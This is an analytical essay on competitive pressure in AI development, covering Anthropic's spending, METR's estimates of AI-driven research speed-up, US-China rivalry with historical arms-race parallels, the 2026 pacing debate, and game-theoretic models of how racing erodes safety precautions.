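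Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of what speed is worth to a company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter level of $17 billion, though revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. While Anthropic waits for cheaper long-term capacity, it rents computing power on short contracts that cost significantly more. It attributes its operating loss of $567 million in the quarter mainly to these contracts. Waiting instead of renting would have saved money, but Anthropic would have served fewer customers or done less research.

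Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which may reflect competition. Large purchase commitments can keep a company in a hurry even after the fear that led to them has faded, because it has to earn enough to pay for what it ordered.

Releases came quickly in late 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 less than a month later. By the following summer, releases of frontier models seemed to slow, as OpenAI and Anthropic held models back. But release dates are a crude measure of progress, since each company decides how much improvement deserves a new version number.

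METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete are more informative. They rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they rose from 3 hours to 12, doubling about every three months.

The main cause of this acceleration at Anthropic appears to be help from AI rather than fiercer competition. METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their tentative conclusion that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered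 more in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. If the central figures are right, the pace rose from 1 to 2, with AI accounting for 0.8 of the increase and everything else, including any increase in competition, accounting for 0.2. A laboratory with no competitors would then also have sped up considerably once its models could do research.

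Competition may still explain part of the 0.8, because a company that fears being overtaken has more reason to build AI that does research and to start using it quickly. METR's figures cover how the work got faster, but not why Anthropic wanted it to. So a faster pace doesn't prove that companies have become more afraid of each other, and the pace could keep rising even if that fear declined.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would do this if it feared losing its lead, but also if it wanted the whole industry to slow down.

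## Fear of rival states

A country that falls behind a rival in AI may have more to fear than a company that loses customers to a competitor. American officials and executives often say that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it and use AI to dominate other countries. This fear affects companies even when nobody inside them shares it, because governments can act on it with money and laws.

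Officials can pay for research, buy AI for the armed forces, relax rules that slow companies down, or stop a rival country from buying advanced chips. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, won a $249 million military deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, its chief executive at the time, warned a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. China's government has invested heavily in AI too.

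Fear of China also gives companies an argument against rules. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

### What the two governments want

The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, by describing the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Under the plan, the administration would remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage US states from regulating AI, and buy more AI, especially for the military.

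American officials have disagreed about what winning the AI race means. Several of President Biden's advisers believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and in October 2022 his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. If the goal is market share, selling chips to Chinese companies can count as a victory, even though it would help China in a race to build AGI. The administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

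China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which made countries rich through wide use.

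Published plans are weaker evidence of a government's intentions than its behaviour, because a government that hoped to surprise its rival would not publish that aim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, and in September 2026 President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies. A government that expected AI to decide who rules the world would probably share less. But giving models away also suits a country that is behind, because it takes customers from the leaders.

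Computing capacity is the best physical evidence, but it fits both accounts of China's aims. Zhipu, a Chinese company that says it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now spend many times that on capital investment every quarter. If China's leaders believed that AGI would settle the contest, they would probably spend more.

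However, Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips. In Anthropic's testimony to a Senate committee, Tarun Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). If he is right, China's small capacity reflects limits on its ability and is little evidence of what it wants.

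How the government uses the chips China already has would be better evidence of its aims. A state racing to AGI would probably gather them into one or two large projects, while a state interested in wide use would leave them spread among many companies. An article in Transformer finds no concerted move to centralise them, which suggests that China is more interested in wide use. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so the two sources are not independent.

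The distinction between building AGI and putting AI into wide use matters less for companies than for governments. DeepSeek and Moonshot say they are pursuing AGI, whatever the national plan emphasises, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the frontier. China could therefore build AGI without its government deciding to race for it, so Americans may have reason to fear Chinese AGI even if they are wrong about the government's priorities.

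### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project shows how a race can outlast the fear that started it. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The fear was reasonable, but by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Americans didn't know this, and they went on to spend about $2 billion and employ well over 100,000 people at the project's peak. In late 1944, American investigators finally found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

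The physicist Joseph Rotblat started work on an atomic bomb in Britain because he feared Germany would build one. By March 1944 he was at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. In a 1985 essay he recalled a dinner that month at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat heard later that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. He left on Christmas Eve, and no other scientist is known to have quit the project on moral grounds.

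Rotblat also described why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct, which matches what Oppenheimer later said about "technically sweet" problems. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others worried about their careers, and most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Rotblat was writing forty years later about people he had disagreed with, so he may have been unfair to them. But the dates support his main point, since Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the scientists still tested the first bomb in July.

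During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, the United States raced to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the missiles America would build in response, made some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap.

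In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was already ahead. Kennedy's administration nevertheless continued a large build-up, and by 1967 the country had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union then built even more and overtook the United States by about 1970. Soviet leaders had other reasons too, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, but the mistaken belief in a missile gap had helped to cause the arms race.

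Correcting a false belief about a rival may not be enough to end a race, because by then people have jobs, contracts and reputations that depend on continuing it. AI is also harder to assess than missiles, since a satellite photograph can show a data centre but not how good the model inside it is.

### Should the United States try to keep a lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give decisive power to whoever built it first, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use this power to make its rule permanent. He also argued that a lead would help with safety, since a country that was well ahead could use part of its lead to make its AI safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

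In May 2026 Anthropic made a related argument that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms. It mainly advised against helping China catch up. This is more modest than Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar construction programme, because a country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival.

The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has said it wants dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would pursue the goals people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. A lead also does not guarantee an agreement. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its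 own bomb three years later.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. It makes careful discussion of safety look like weakness, and it can persuade the other side to start racing. They saw a separate danger in the race itself, which rewards cutting corners, and another in the power a winner would have. The missile gap supports their warning about rhetoric. There is less evidence from AI, but Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards.

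In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from Aschenbrenner's main assumption but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rival has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. AI that can become that powerful quickly is also harder to control. So the beliefs that make winning seem essential also imply that racing is more likely to end in war or a loss of control. A government that won might also use the technology to escape democratic limits at home.

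They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each gains by racing whatever the other does. These invented values for one country show a trust dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth only 6 because the rival may attack and the AI may escape control. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is greater than 1/3. But if racing alone were worth 15, racing would be better at every value of p, and the country would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that disagree about how dangerous it is to win can therefore rationally reach opposite conclusions.

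This argument is strong against someone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly and bring decisive power. It is much weaker against Sacks's version of the race, in which the prize is market share and the loser has no reason to start a war. A government that believes, even mistakenly, that loss of control is science fiction will also value racing alone much more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

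Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race. A country that starts one may lose it. The race may cause a war, for instance by encouraging governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons or by adding to tensions over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Humanity may also lose control of AI, because racing leaves less time for safety research and makes countries less willing to share it.

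They think losing control of superintelligence deserves the most attention because a country could win the race and still suffer from it. They are less sure that the race would lead to war, since leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and attacking a nuclear-armed country is dangerous. But dismissing superintelligence would also make leaders slow to notice the danger of losing control of it.

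### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies in democracies coordinate first and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. But Amodei wrote that pacing by democracies alone would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

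The arithmetic of this limit explains much of the dispute. Let the American lead be L months of progress at the normal pace, and let American companies slow to a fraction s of that pace while Chinese companies move at a fraction v. The lead then lasts

L / (v − s) months.

If American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead lasts a year. If restrictions cut the Chinese pace to 80%, it lasts 20 months. Restrictions on chips and on copying American models therefore allow more time for pacing, and Amodei asked for both. Chinese companies that learn from American releases might also slow down somewhat when American companies do, which would make the lead last longer.

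Some Chinese commentators see Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times used the phrase "Cold War playbook" to criticize the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

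China's foreign ministry was milder. Asked about the American executives, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, without naming anyone, that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). The next day, he said that it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could develop effective solutions on its own (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He neither accepted nor explicitly rejected a slowdown.

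In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) interpret China's response as a rejection. Singer thinks the response probably reflects current relations between the countries and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is a guess, but such signs could persuade Chinese officials even if they don't trust Amodei.

In the United States, Trump dismissed the warnings, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, was among those who argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's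 former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted AI to be disciplined by product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than by a system of approvals.

Sacks can fairly ask for a sacrifice as a sign of sincerity, but a sincere company could still refuse to make one. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, with neither willing to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Anthropic could believe everything in Amodei's essay and still fear losing its customers to OpenAI within weeks. In that case, its refusal to slow down alone would have little to do with China.

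### When China is a motive and when it is an argument

An executive can fear China and also find that fear useful. The claim that fear of China motivates a company to move fast requires evidence that the company would behave differently if China were further behind.

OpenAI's early history suggests that its leaders sometimes used China mainly as an argument. The New Yorker, cited by Transformer, reported that Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Emails made public by Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders worried mostly about DeepMind in those years. OpenAI's 2025 comments on plans for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one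 to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Because OpenAI cited China in every proposal, fear of China doesn't explain why it made any particular one.

Companies draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between the United States and China. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese models, wants to keep the best chips out of China. Both companies may be sincere, but each position also serves the company's business interests, so neither is good evidence that the company fears China.

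Mark Zuckerberg's record shows how such arguments can change with a company's interests. In 2016, when he was courting the Chinese government, he went for a widely publicised jog around Tiananmen Square. In 2018, testifying to senators after a scandal over users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation could let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

In September 2025 Anthropic banned companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models, wherever they were based. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had done this. Refusing paying customers is better evidence of fear of a rival state than an essay is. But the ban also makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, so a company that feared only commercial competition might have done the same.

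A person's earlier views can also help show whether a belief is sincere. Chhabra worked in the Biden White House, and WIRED traced the key work on chip export controls to him and others, so he supported the controls before he had any stake in Anthropic's success. His belief is probably sincere. It is less clear what his sincerity shows about the company, which can choose to hire people whose convictions suit its business.

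The internal alarms at Google and OpenAI were mainly about American competitors. OpenAI did raise one over DeepSeek, but a company can worry about losing users to a Chinese product without being worried about national security.

A manager who believes that a Chinese lead would endanger the world should want to protect the company's models from Chinese spies, even if doing so slows research, while one who mainly wants to beat OpenAI would accept less protection in exchange for speed. Internal records of decisions about security spending, showing what managers knew about the threat and how much delay they accepted, would be better evidence of their motives than anything they have told Congress about China.

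## Mathematical models of a race with a safety choice

Fear of a rival, whether a company or a country, gives a developer a reason to take less care. How much less also depends on how far ahead the developer is, how many rivals it has and what it knows about them. Researchers have studied these effects with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some of their findings are surprising, but the models contain almost no data about real companies, so they are evidence only of what follows from their assumptions.

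### How a rival limits the leader's caution

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, so more precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

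Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the laggard accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − D. Cutting is the better choice when

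s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. If it chose a higher level, the laggard would be tempted to choose less safety than the leader and win.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.25 instead, with the same technology and the same team abilities, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

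The leader wins in both cases, and it would also have won if both teams had been completely safe. With enmity of 0.5, complete safety would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard. In the equilibrium they get 0.4 and 0.2, which is 60% less for each. But complete safety doesn't last, because the laggard could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The same is true of larger groups. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, gives the payoff that each of n teams can expect before anyone knows who is ahead. This payoff equals the expected level of safety multiplied by a number that depends only on n and e. Anything that lowers expected safety therefore lowers every team's expected payoff in the same proportion. Even entirely selfish companies in this position would all gain from a binding agreement.

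### More teams and more information

The results for larger groups depend on how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues make each team's capability a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is 1, the gap between the most and least capable possible teams equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. A larger µ means capability matters more.

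If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same level of safety, s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of x. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity, e, or the number of teams, n, rises.

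The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

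Going from two teams to five makes every case in the table more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams would be, so the leader has less room for caution. Five teams are safer than two only when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. This is because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five is rarely weak.

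The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or only endanger a victory they would have had anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. In the first row of the table, this knowledge lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, but with two teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

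According to the 2013 paper, ignorance was a fair description of AI research at the time, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now because companies test their models on many of the same public benchmarks and evaluators such as METR publish comparisons, so each frontier developer has a reasonable idea of its position. The formula D/e, which assumes full knowledge, probably fits the industry better today than it did in 2013.

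### Which conduct spreads

Teams in that model choose their level of safety once, but real companies make such choices repeatedly and can copy each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with a fixed number of development steps. A safe developer pays for precautions at every step. An unsafe developer skips them and moves v times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Each step brings in some revenue, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize.

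Developers in this model race in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more, rather than working out an equilibrium. The mathematics shows which behavior becomes dominant. Some developers follow a conditional strategy of starting safely and then copying what their competitor did in the previous round.

If the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of a setback. Count the prize as 1 for each round that a safe developer would need to reach it. A developer's average earnings per round are then:

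| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, earning 0.5 each per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 1.5 per round, but has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so it earns 0.6 on average. Two unsafe developers split that 0.6. Skipping precautions earns more against either kind of competitor, so it spreads until everyone earns 0.3 instead of 0.5.

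Everyone does better if all are safe when 1/2 is greater than v(1 − p)/2, that is, when

p > 1 − 1/v.

But safe conduct takes over only if it earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe competitors. That requires 1/2 + 0 to be greater than v(1 − p) + v(1 − p)/2, which gives a stricter condition:

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

When v is 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. If the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers become safe without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed only in this range. Below 33%, unsafe conduct also spreads, but it leaves developers better off. When more than two developers compete, the range that needs regulation grows, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

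In this model, a 30% chance of losing everything can count as good for all because "all" means the developers, whose average earnings are the measure of social welfare. In the main version, the setback hurts only the developer that skipped precautions, while an extension spreads the harm among the competitors. Those odds may suit a company that hopes for an enormous prize, but they wouldn't suit members of the public who share the danger but not the prize.

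When the finish is a long way off, developers depend on the revenue from each round, and the problem can reverse. Han and colleagues assume that unsafe conduct is sometimes discovered, in which case customers avoid the product for that round. With their standard figures (a market worth 4 per round and precautions that cost 1), a 10% risk of a setback and a 50% chance of discovery, two unsafe developers earn 1.35 each per round, while two safe ones earn only 1. But when a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe one earns 1.8 and the unsafe one 1.08, because the safe one gets the whole market whenever the other is caught. Safe conduct therefore spreads, although all the developers would earn more if they were all unsafe.

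In such cases Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take risks. This advice holds only if an accident at one company does little harm to people outside the industry. It is reasonable for software that recommends films, but not for a system that its makers think might escape human control.

Whether AI companies are in a short race or a long one depends partly on what they believe. Anthropic's current revenue is not negligible compared with a distant prize, but the prize dominates for an executive who expects AGI within two years and values it in the trillions. Han and colleagues note that talk about how close AGI is might change the race. In their model, a false belief that the finish is near would be enough to make skipping precautions attractive.

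### Does a longer lead make a race safer?

The formula D/e assumes that the team with the higher score is certain to win, so a team that is behind never has to carry out its threat to cut corners. Under this assumption, a longer lead always allows more safety. That seems to support Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should get well ahead of China and use part of its lead for caution, but later models drop the assumption.

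Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their model of two countries, the chance that the one with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × g)),

where g is the gap between the scores and m is how decisive the race is. With a gap of 0.2, the country in front wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety becomes D/e again.

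Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning only slightly. It also changes the effect of information. Two countries that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are nearly level and drop most of their precautions. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge does when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. The 2013 paper's warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead can settle.

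Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as people understand the technology better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take and were spending heavily and in secret. AI may have changed in a similar way, since developers can now predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, which they could not do in 2013.

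Their other historical cases fit the model. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to catch up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, because the researchers knew how they had turned out when choosing them.

They also consider a version in which the losing country can cause a disaster, for instance by testing a weapon before its rival finishes. Each side then takes less care, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better than the original, since companies release powerful models long before anyone has won.

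A longer lead can be more dangerous than a close race. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two countries learn about a technology over time. In each period, a country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Whether a lead is safe depends mostly on whether the country behind prefers to gamble.

A simplified version of its decision shows why. Suppose that the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, which costs it e, while a disaster costs it 1. If it deploys now, there is a probability d of disaster and a probability q that nothing happens, in which case it loses anyway. Otherwise it wins. Its expected loss from deploying is d + qe, so it gambles when

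e(1 − q) > d.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 11% and the chance that nothing happens, q, is 50%. The laggard then gambles if its enmity is above 0.22. If it caught up, it would understand the same technology better and might deploy it with a risk of only 1%, so helping it catch up could make the world safer. But if its technology is so poor that q is 95%, the left side can't exceed 0.05, and the laggard waits however much it hates the leader.

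A lead is safest when the laggard has no real chance of catching up or doesn't much mind losing, and most dangerous when the laggard is desperate and can still catch up. China is only months behind the American frontier and probably can still catch up, so much depends on how much its government would mind losing. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should try to adjust the gap between the leader and the laggard. They think it may work better to reduce enmity, the only factor in their model that never lowers the risk when it rises.

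They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, both countries deploy their most powerful technology at once if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, both hold back at first. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to deploy immediately, which would raise the total risk. Further improvements clearly help only once the technology is safe enough that everyone is using it. This is an argument for waiting to share small safety advances until they add up to a large one, but not a good reason to avoid doing the research.

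### Racing for something not worth having

In all these models, somebody gains from winning. Fernández Domingos and Han list *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a 2025 paper by Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University, among the work on how competition encourages risky deployment and too little investment in safety. In 2026, Polborn and two colleagues described a race that can continue even when winning is bad for the winner.

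*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts more of them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

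A company can rationally race to build AGI even if it expects to lose by building it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 1,000, and otherwise earns its builder 100. The expected value of building it is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65. If a competitor builds it instead, the company faces the same risk with no chance of profit, so its expected value is −150. Each company would therefore rather build AGI than let a competitor build it, though all of them would prefer that nobody did. This is the replacement argument, but it does not require any company to believe that it is more careful than the others.

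In this model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the same critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit in advance, or a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* (December 2025) examines why the United States and China were speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. The usual theory of investment predicts that people will delay a decision when the uncertainty is extreme. Tan explains the acceleration as pre-emption, with each side afraid to move second.

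### Fear, ambition and curiosity in the formulas

Enmity looks like a measure of fear or hatred, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it also includes greed. Suppose that winning is worth V to a company, a rival's safe victory is worth L, and a disaster costs X. Rescaling these values so that winning counts as 1 and disaster as 0 gives

e = (V − L) / (V + X).

The numerator is the first-mover advantage, and the denominator is the difference in value between winning and disaster. Each motive changes the fraction differently. The next table starts with a company that values first place at 100 and second place at 30, then changes one assumption at a time. The leader is ahead by 0.2 throughout, and both teams share the same values.

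| | V | L | X | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0.35 | 43% |
| More ambition | 300 | 30 | 100 | 0.68 | 70% |
| More fear of the rival | 100 | −50 | 100 | 0.75 | 73% |
| Curiosity that anyone's success satisfies | 200 | 130 | 100 | 0.23 | 14% |
| More fear of disaster | 100 | 30 | 900 | 0.07 | 0% |

Ambition raises V, the value of one's own victory, but no prize is large enough to push enmity above 1 as long as a rival's victory is better than a disaster. Fear of the rival lowers L, the value of the rival's victory, and can push enmity above 1, because someone who expects that victory to bring permanent tyranny may consider it worse than a disaster. A founder with that fear may accept risks that no amount of greed would justify. Armstrong and colleagues leave such cases out of their paper, but some statements by OpenAI's founders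 about an "AGI dictatorship" come close to describing one.

Fear of disaster has the opposite effect to fear of a rival, so it matters which of the two people feel. X is smaller for shareholders than for the public, so a company run for its shareholders behaves as if its enmity were higher, even if nobody there feels hostile toward the rival.

Curiosity lowers enmity if a company's researchers would be just as pleased to read the answer in someone else's paper as to find it themselves. In that case, curiosity adds the same amount to V and L. The difference between them doesn't change, but a disaster becomes worse by comparison because nobody learns anything after one. A scientist's desire to make the discovery personally adds only to V, as ambition does. If rivals keep their methods secret, curiosity adds nothing to L.

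In the model of Han and colleagues, ambition corresponds to the final prize, and curiosity to a reward developers receive for each step whether or not they win. A bigger prize, like a shorter race, makes unsafe conduct spread more easily. A bigger reward for each step has the opposite effect, because developers then have more to lose from a setback. However, unsafe developers also take steps faster, so a researcher impatient for answers may be tempted to skip precautions even without caring about the prize.

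### What the models leave out

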